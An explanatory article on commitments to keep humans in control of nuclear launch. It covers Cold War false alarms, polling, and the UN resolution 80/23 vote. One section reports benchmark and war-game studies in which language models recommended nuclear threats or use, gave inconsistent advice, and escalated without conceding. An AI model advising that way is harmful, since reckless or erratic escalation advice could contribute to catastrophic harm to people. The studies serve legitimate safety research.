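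Secrecy is one likely reason. McGuire said the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, and experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had endorsed human control of powerful weapons in general terms while avoiding direct statements about nuclear launch. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has noted that states keep their military uses of AI opaque to preserve an advantage. A state that makes a promise about everything that informs its nuclear decisions invites questions about what that includes. The sentence Xi eventually accepted mentions only the decision, so it reveals almost nothing about Chinese procedures.

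China may also have objected to the source of the proposal. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that Chinese diplomacy aimed to counterbalance American efforts to set AI standards, and that China often resists the word "responsible" as politically loaded. Lawfare noted that the United States had already made the promise alone, so it had no concession to offer in return. Lawfare also pointed to what psychologists call reactive devaluation, negotiators' tendency to think less of a proposal simply because a rival made it.

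China's record only partly fits this explanation. At the February 2023 Hague summit, run by the Netherlands and South Korea, China signed the general call to action but not the American declaration launched there. However, it also refused the Seoul text, which was not an American document. That refusal proves little about nuclear weapons, because governments decline summit texts for many reasons. Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that both countries declined to join a declaration at a later summit. The American pledge on nuclear launch stayed in force despite that decision.

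Secrecy and rivalry explain China's delay well enough without the more worrying possibility that it wanted to keep automated launch available. China does have a motive to keep that option, since the Pentagon has reported for several years that Beijing is preparing to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, which leaves very little time for a decision. But evidence of an actual plan is missing. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that nothing showed any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its command systems or its formal decision-making. China also eventually made the pledge without visibly changing its forces, which would be surprising if it had been protecting a programme. Secrecy and rivalry also suggest that the rule could be easy for China's forces to follow even though agreeing to it publicly, at American urging, was difficult for its diplomats.

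Russia delayed partly because the hosts of the summits in The Hague and Seoul did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine, so it was never asked there to endorse what China refused. Its documented objection in December 2024 to undefined terms in international agreements was about drafting and is weak evidence of its intentions. The suspicion that Moscow wants to keep its options open rests mainly on Perimeter. But Russia may not have had to choose between Perimeter and the pledge, because its 2026 statement that human judgment plays "a decisive role" could describe a system that leaves the last step to one officer in a bunker.

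## How false alarms made the rule easy to accept

Long before anyone proposed the pledge, computers in the United States and the Soviet Union gave false alarms of nuclear attack, and people recognized the errors in time. The best known of these people is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who worked in early warning. His story makes human control of nuclear launch sound like common sense, but it is a better argument for keeping people in early warning than for a promise about who makes the final decision.

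### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites, known as Oko. The armed forces had accepted the system for service only the previous December. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven satellites in operation that night. Relations with the West were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In 1981, the KGB had made watching for a Western nuclear strike its main objective, according to a speech by its chairman that the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, found in Ukrainian files.

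A siren went off and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov's job was to register any attack and report it to the leadership, but for a few moments he couldn't move. He told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but that he knew every second of delay used up time his leaders would need.

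His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. Other specialists, who were looking at the satellite's pictures, saw no missile. Petrov's instructions treated them as a support service and told him to go by the computer, but he had several reasons not to trust it:

- He expected an American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, and the computer had reported five.
- A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in such a tense year.
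- The system was still unproven and had raised false alarms before.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he wasn't sure a real one could have done so in those conditions.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov phoned the duty officer at Soviet army headquarters and reported that the missile warning was a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

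According to Podvig, the computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, probably as far as the General Staff in Moscow. Petrov told his superiors that the warning they had already received was wrong. Popular versions often say he kept the alarm to himself, and the BBC's article begins that way before it describes his phone call. His superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, not for his judgement.

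The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit at the time, about 32,000 kilometres up. It was viewing the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, almost along the edge of the Earth. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected infrared light that looked like rocket exhaust. As one cloud after another caught the sun, the computer would have counted more launches.

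Forden and colleagues present this as a guess, but it fits the Soviet investigation, which concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same fields from a second angle.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, falsely reported a Soviet strike. Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. He hadn't woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. This account comes from the memoirs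 of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes alongside declassified documents.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that explanation. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president wasn't aboard. The officers caught the error by checking the sensors directly. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites could detect a Soviet launch almost anywhere on Earth and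 the radars could detect incoming missiles, and neither showed an attack.

A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to other command centres to test the lines, and each message had a space for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Early on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles, including a group of 220 that had supposedly already landed.

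The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screen, because its data arrived by another route. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, that officers at the other centres could also see that no radar or satellite had detected anything. He said they had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Another false alarm occurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same computer to find the fault.

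In the Norwegian alarm of 25 January 1995, by contrast, a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula correctly detected a real rocket. Scientists had launched a Black Brant XII from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was larger than any rocket launched from the site before, and it rose to about 1,500 kilometres. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the message probably never reached the radar crew. In the usual account, officers followed the rocket until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides merely showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked the day after the launch.

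### What Petrov's job was

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess warnings, the second step in the chain from warning to launch, and several command centres stood between him and anyone who could order a strike. His case therefore supports having people who can compare a warning with other evidence and tell their superiors that a computer is wrong. A government could keep a promise that a human will make the final decision and still replace everyone at Serpukhov-15 with software. Its leader would then have a few minutes to respond to a warning rated "highest", with nobody like Petrov to report it as a malfunction.

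The false alarms of June 1980 show that having a person present may add little. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents, which disagree on some times. NORAD declared all clear within about three minutes and assessed the data as false again at 2.40 a.m. At 2.49 an officer at the Pentagon nevertheless raised the alarm to the level just below the one that brings in the president, which caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The alarm lasted more than half an hour. A Senate report said the officer did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig calls "way too generous".

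Podvig attributes the operators' response to their checklists, which didn't cover what to do about a machine they didn't trust. They had sensor data showing no attack but still gave weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter, because the people there might not know how the system had reached its conclusion either. In his words, having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

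AI could still be useful in early warning. Software trained to recognise sunlit clouds might have prevented the false alarm Petrov received. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects that use AI for early warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot a sensor that has begun to fail. Agahi worries that such systems may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

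Petrov used that kind of context when he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. This was a sensible rule of thumb, but it could have been wrong. An enemy that wanted to kill the leadership before it could respond might well begin with a few missiles. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about this kind of attack when they called for an American Dead Hand.

### Whether he prevented a war

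According to the BBC's article, a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack in 1983. Podvig considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely" because of how Soviet procedure worked. A confirmed warning would have gone to the General Staff, which would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the circuits that would carry a launch order but didn't launch anything. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

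The Soviet Union could wait because it had designed its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The operators and commanders also knew that their warning system was unreliable. Soviet documents from the 1980s discussed letting Perimeter issue a launch order automatically in a crisis, after telling the enemy that this mode was on, but the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never ran that way.

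A passage from Chatham House, the London institute, takes a middle position, crediting Petrov with defusing a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, a serious step but still short of war. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading scholar of launch procedures, was more alarmed. He described the Soviet system of 1983 as geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly.

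The disagreement is partly about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive has published warnings from members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, and concludes that senior figures feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, the historian Simon Miles disputes the belief that a NATO exercise that November nearly led to war.

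Podvig has the stronger case on procedure, because people who think war was close rarely explain who would have launched, or on what evidence. But he acknowledges that almost no documents exist on Soviet nuclear accidents, so he has to rely on memoirs and interviews. Leaders who expected an attack might also not have followed the procedure. Even so, Petrov's report probably prevented one of several failures that would all have been needed to start a war.

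If Podvig is right, the decision to wait for explosions protected the world more than any one officer did. Waiting gives people time to discover mistakes, which a promise to keep a human in control does not. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia as a possible reason for nuclear use, and in 2024 Russia added a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep enemies uncertain and that Russia still follows its old practice of waiting.

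### Cases where people were wrong

People look very good in stories about false alarms. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time, but would be useless in a real attack. Brown saw the problem in 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause "a real alarm to be ignored".

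An officer who doubts an alarm is usually right to do so. Suppose that the chance of a surprise attack on any night is one in a million, that the warning system never misses a real attack, and that it raises a false alarm one night in a thousand. Over a million nights it will produce about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so an officer who hears the siren should think it about 99.9 per cent likely to be false. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand per night, and an alarm would then be as likely to be real as false. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. A computer could do this calculation too, but it is hard to judge how likely an attack is on a given night, because neither people nor machines have any record of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

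The record also contains mistakes that people made:

- On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East was showing it to a visiting party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it sent an alarm about Chinese missiles all the way to the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land.
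- The Korean airliner died at the hands of the same Air Defence Forces in which Petrov served. People made the decisions throughout, and they took a passenger jet for a spy plane.
- In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.
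- In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for an attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it.

Machines also get little credit for what they detect correctly. In 1979 and 1980, American sensors picked up enough real rocket launches and other physical events to cause between 1,500 and 2,000 routine conferences a year, and officers judged fewer than a hundred a year to be potential threats to North America. People, for their part, caught an error in a little-known case from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. The staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

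Most of these cases don't involve nuclear launch, and they aren't a representative sample. But they show that people can make errors as well as catch them. Petrov doubted bad data, but the *Vincennes* crew misread good data under pressure. A second source of evidence helped in nearly every alarm that ended well, and requiring a human to take part doesn't ensure that the person will have one or use it.

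### How campaigners and diplomats use the story

Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2006 a campaign group honoured him at the United Nations in New York. Russia's UN mission responded that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, since a decision would have needed confirmation from several systems. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI as well as nuclear weapons, gave his family a $50,000 award, and Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, praised him at the ceremony.

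Retellings of Stanislav Petrov's story tend to leave out the layers of command above him. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* introduces him as a man known for saving the world from nuclear war. Despite its title, *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, claims only that he "may have saved the world". The Arms Control Association sets his case beside the false alarms of 1979 and 1995, and repeats his later claim that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. AI Incident Database's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* lists the case among AI failures, although the algorithm was far simpler than most of what people now call AI.

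Films had already made people wary of machines controlling nuclear weapons, so Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, hardly needed to explain why AI "should not be in the loop" on nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz open their paper on automated launch with the Doomsday Machine from *Dr. Strangelove*, Skynet from *The Terminator* and the war-gaming computer in *WarGames*, which reached cinemas a few months before Petrov's alarm.

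There is less evidence that the false alarms led governments to make the pledge. The key sentences of the national statements don't mention the alarms, and Chris McGuire's colleagues at the Pentagon found the proposal weird when he first raised it in 2021. Stories about the alarms probably did more to make the rule acceptable to the public and other governments than to persuade the officials who drafted it.

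### What the public thinks

Recent polls suggest that the public agrees with the principle, though most are about lethal force in general. The largest, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, France, Britain, the United States and five other places. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on tasks that kill nobody to lethal force without human control. The last was the least popular in all nine places. Respondents were fairly accepting of the other uses, especially if they thought AI was useful in general. Oddly, those who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they felt their country had no choice.

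American polls show how much the wording matters. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a Washington think tank in February, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats. A few days later, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, asked 2,200 adults two questions. About three quarters agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", but only 57 per cent rejected letting AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life in war", while 29 per cent accepted it. The second question was badly designed and may have confused people, because it was phrased as "Do you believe" but the possible answers were degrees of agreement.

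Opposition to AI weapons also depends on what other countries do. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing them and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion changed when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was working on them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). A government might therefore find a promise it makes alone harder to defend at home than one that other countries share.

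In their British surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz covered automated nuclear launch, but they asked how people would react to a Russian threat, not whether any country should have such a system. The public expected more accidents from automation, as Petrov's story would suggest, but MPs did not. People may also doubt the human the rule leaves in charge. In a survey of Americans with military training, taken during the Iran crisis of June 2025 and reported by UMass Amherst, only 32 per cent wanted the president to keep sole authority to launch.

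### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers now have a modern counterpart to the false alarms. They ask language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what to do in an imaginary nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest such experiment so far. It has 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers changed the country and added sentences about danger to the state to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times.

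The models almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios, and Claude never did. Threats were far more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible increased the share for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

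Jensen and colleagues also found that many models changed their answers when they got the same prompt again, with only the order of the options shuffled:

| Model | Escalation prompts where all five answers matched | Prompts where some answers were nuclear and others were not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
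| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

A president would get little use from an adviser who recommends a nuclear threat and then, a moment later, something milder on the same facts. But consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

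Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested longer crises, in which models led opposing states and responded to each other over many turns. According to Jensen and colleagues, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Their threats provoked the other side to escalate more often than they made it yield. Under pressure, the models would reduce the violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew. These results may differ from the benchmark's because a model that answers one question never has to respond to an opponent's next move.

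This research had an early success with the press and campaigners in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues put an older generation of models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, in ways that were sudden and hard to predict. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The newer studies test better models, and the benchmark uses real countries, so the 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest.

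None of these experiments shows how likely a model would be to start a war. The benchmark has no correct answers, and no human experts took it, so nobody can say whether choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 23 per cent of cases is reckless or roughly what strategists would advise. In an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The benchmark's fixed choices also leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending private signals or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. All the prompts were in English, and another study found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they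 reasoned in Japanese.

Petrov's task also differed from the one in the experiments. He had to judge whether there was an attack at all, while the models had to advise on what to do once a crisis had begun. But human judgment may be inconsistent too. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the attack as real. If he was right, the Soviet system's response to the same alarm would have depended on who was on shift.

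## How loose wording allowed agreement, and why nuclear states opposed a UN text

The governments behind the pledge have never agreed on which parts of a nuclear launch it covers. Some of their statements cover the crews who assess warnings and those who fire the missiles, while others cover only the leader's decision. They could leave the question unsettled because each government wrote its own statement or joined a small group whose wording suited it. In 2025 Mexico asked all of them to accept a single text at the United Nations, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

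### One launch under several wordings

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of several missiles. An AI system compares the signal with radar data and records of earlier launches, rates the attack as real and ranks the responses planners have prepared. The leader hears the result and approves the top-ranked option four minutes later. A person has made the decision, though software did most of the assessment and advising.

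The sentence that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 allows this. It covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the fourth step in the chain from warning to launch, and a human took that step. It would allow this even if no officer had checked the software's assessment before the leader heard it. It would also allow software to transmit the order and launch the missiles without crews, since both happen after the decision.

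The wording that France, Britain and the United States adopted in 2022 is much wider. It requires human "control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision. A judgement that missiles are on their way directly informs that decision, so a person has to help make the judgement. It would be enough for an officer to review the software's assessment before passing it on. Sending the assessment straight from the software to the leader would break the commitment, as would a launch without crews.

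The 2022 wording is still loose. Each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". "Involvement" doesn't require the person to have enough time, a second source of data or permission to overrule the machine, so an officer with thirty seconds and one screen would count as involved. The American national version is firmer, because a system with a human in the loop has to wait for authorisation, but the person authorising it might still know only what the software shows.

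Russia's 2026 report says human judgement plays "a decisive role" but doesn't specify at which step. A leader who approves the first option has the last word, which Russia could fairly call decisive. A critic could reply that a leader with four minutes and one recommendation merely ratified a judgement the software had already made. India's sentence of February 2026 refers to "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which might include raising the alert level but hardly covers assessing a warning. Britain's 2022 strategy promises "human political control" at all times, which puts a politician in charge but doesn't specify who, or what, advises the politician.

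The automated system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 is harder to classify. The president would approve its responses in advance, so a government could argue that a human had already made the decision. The table applies the main texts to that system and to three versions of the first example. The entries are plain readings of the wording, not official interpretations.

| Wording | Officers check the AI's assessment, then the leader chooses | The leader chooses on an assessment nobody has checked | The leader chooses, then software transmits the order and fires | Software fires under a plan the leader approved earlier |
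|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| China and US, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably forbidden |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for the decision, so a leader who approved the first option after forty seconds would comply with all of them.

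Xi accepted the narrowest wording two months after China, whose endorsement had been the hardest to get, declined the Western formula in Seoul. The setting had also changed from a large summit to a meeting of two presidents, so the shorter wording doesn't fully explain his acceptance. But the loose wording let each government endorse human control while taking it to mean the procedures it already had.

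### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. Its first partners were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. Ten more countries later joined as sponsors. The consultations led to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly states what it wants.

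1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines "affirming and operationalizing" that control, and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily, how they are putting this into practice.
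3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for a resolution that is not legally binding. The demand applies to whole systems, with or without AI, so it could include the software that tracks which missiles are ready to fire. The Western formula covers that software only if it is critical to a decision. But "oversight" is looser than "involvement", because a supervisor who could switch off a warning program might be overseeing it without looking at any particular warning. That is why the table lists the resolution as "unclear" in two cases where it lists the Western wording as "forbidden". In those two cases, France, Britain and the United States had already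 promised more than the Assembly clearly asked for.

The most demanding word, "operationalizing", is in the second paragraph. To operationalise human control, a government would have to write procedures that specify, for example, who must approve an assessment and what they must check first. The word "initiate" could also cause problems. In the example above, the leader makes the decision, but a strict reader might conclude that the AI system initiated it by raising the alarm and presenting the options.

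The draft gives the nuclear powers generous safeguards. Their reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive. When Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October, it pointed out that the text would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt later complained that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition while seeking agreement, and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

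In the preamble, which sets out its reasons, the Assembly recalls the nuclear powers' pledges. It takes note of the Xi–Biden sentence and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It then quotes the wider formula but credits it only to France and Britain, although the United States had helped write it. The Assembly also expresses concern that AI could leave "shortened action and response windows", but does not ask anyone to lengthen them.

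The phrase "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, or a close variant, appears four times. It probably made the text easier to accept for countries that reject nuclear weapons altogether and don't want to seem to approve of a launch because a human orders it. Zimbabwe voted for the text but told the committee that its vote did not license any use or threat of use. American diplomats cut the nuclear sentence from their own declaration in 2023, and one guess is that they did so because non-nuclear governments had the same worry. Zimbabwe's statement lends some support to that guess.

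### How states voted

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the nuclear text on 31 October 2025, according to the official UN record. The Arms Control Association reported the date as 6 November, the day the committee voted on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly adopted the nuclear text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

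Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution in the Assembly: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons.

The committee can approve a text without a vote unless a state requests one. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a compilation by a disarmament group, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that requested one. The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. One was a warning in the preamble about AI's technical limits, including malfunctions, intrusion, bias and hallucinations (false statements that AI systems sometimes produce). The other kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda.

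| State | Warning about AI's technical limits | Keeping the subject on the agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |
| All committee votes (for, against, abstaining) | 94, 8, 47 | 101, 7, 43 | 115, 8, 44 |

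States did not vote separately on the first paragraph, which demands human control. A government that accepted this demand but disliked the rest could have asked for a separate vote, supported that paragraph and opposed the text as a whole. India asked for one on another nuclear text in the same session because it rejected a call to join the NPT. A separate vote would have shown publicly which governments objected to human control itself.

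American allies voted almost as a bloc. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the committee, as did Japan and South Korea, but Australia voted in favour. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series of summits whose 2024 text repeated the Western pledge, so they were abstaining on a principle they had helped to promote. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole text but voted to keep the subject on the agenda, which suggests they objected more to this draft than to the topic.

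### What the opponents objected to

The three Western nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave one reason for opposing the resolution. In their joint *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), which covers nine disarmament texts, they wrote that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 pledge, including the words "informing and executing". The Trump administration had therefore adopted the pledge with that wording seven months before its national report to the NPT conference.

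They have a point, because the preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as helping inspectors verify that a country has destroyed its weapons. It does not mention that better software might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983. A government that heeded the text's warnings might keep an old, unreliable system for fear of a new one. India similarly argued that AI could improve nuclear command and control and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland objected that the paragraph on technical limits mixed general computer problems with dangers specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

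But Switzerland and Australia shared the Western complaint and still voted for the resolution. Switzerland abstained only on that paragraph, and Australia asked for more balance. The complaint also seems inconsistent with the Western pledge, since the 2022 paper did not mention AI, let alone its benefits. The lack of praise for AI seems a weak reason to vote against a demand that the three governments had already largely accepted, especially when they could have abstained, as Japan did for much the same reason.

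Russia's representative also told the committee that states had not agreed on a definition of AI or of human control, so any declaration would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. The resolution avoids the term "meaningful human control", which Russia had criticised in 2024, but it doesn't define the words it uses instead. Switzerland thought the text ignored what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons, and India said that states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts. Without definitions, one government could claim that an officer watching a screen was exercising control, and another could cite the same sentence to accuse it of breaking its word.

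The resolution partly answers Russia's objection that common understandings were missing, because its third paragraph asks states to develop them. Russia's own phrase about human judgment, published half a year after the vote, is no clearer than the resolution's wording. Russia could reply that it decides what its own statement means, whereas 193 governments can argue over a UN text. This difference probably explains why Russia accepts vague wording in its own statement but not in the resolution.

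Russia's other objections were about where and when to hold the discussion. It argued that states should not separate AI from strategic stability, the broader question of whether any nuclear power has reason to strike first, and that the countries with nuclear weapons should do most of the talking because the subject is so sensitive. It did not elaborate, but a case for this is easy to make. A government that fears a sudden strike on its leaders wants the fastest warning it can get. It might accept limits on automation only if its rivals limited the missiles that could reach it so quickly, which Mexico could not offer because it has none. A debate among 193 governments could also put pressure on open countries to disclose their procedures while secretive ones said nothing.

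Mexico spoke before Russia and, under the committee's rules, could not explain its vote on its own text. It argued that the Assembly had to begin addressing the danger because failing to do so could lead to a catastrophe. Australia, speaking in support, agreed that the nuclear powers were responsible for managing these risks and had to be part of any future discussion, but did not conclude that other countries should stay out of that discussion. Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a mistaken launch, so it is fair for them to ask about safeguards, even if they can't design them.

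Russia also called the initiative premature, arguing that it would prejudge wider talks on military AI. Yet Russia voted against the companion resolution on AI in the military domain, which provided for those talks. The United States also voted against it, having supported an earlier version in 2024, and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on the companion resolution, so their objections, unlike those of the United States and Russia, seem to have been specific to the nuclear resolution.

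Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, report that Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks outside command and control, and to recognise that nuclear states manage and disclose their systems differently. The first request fits Pakistan's vote for the paragraph on AI's technical limits, the only vote by any nuclear-armed state for any part of the text. The second amounts to a defence of secrecy. If a country with a small arsenal published how it protects its launch orders, a stronger neighbour could use that information to disrupt them.

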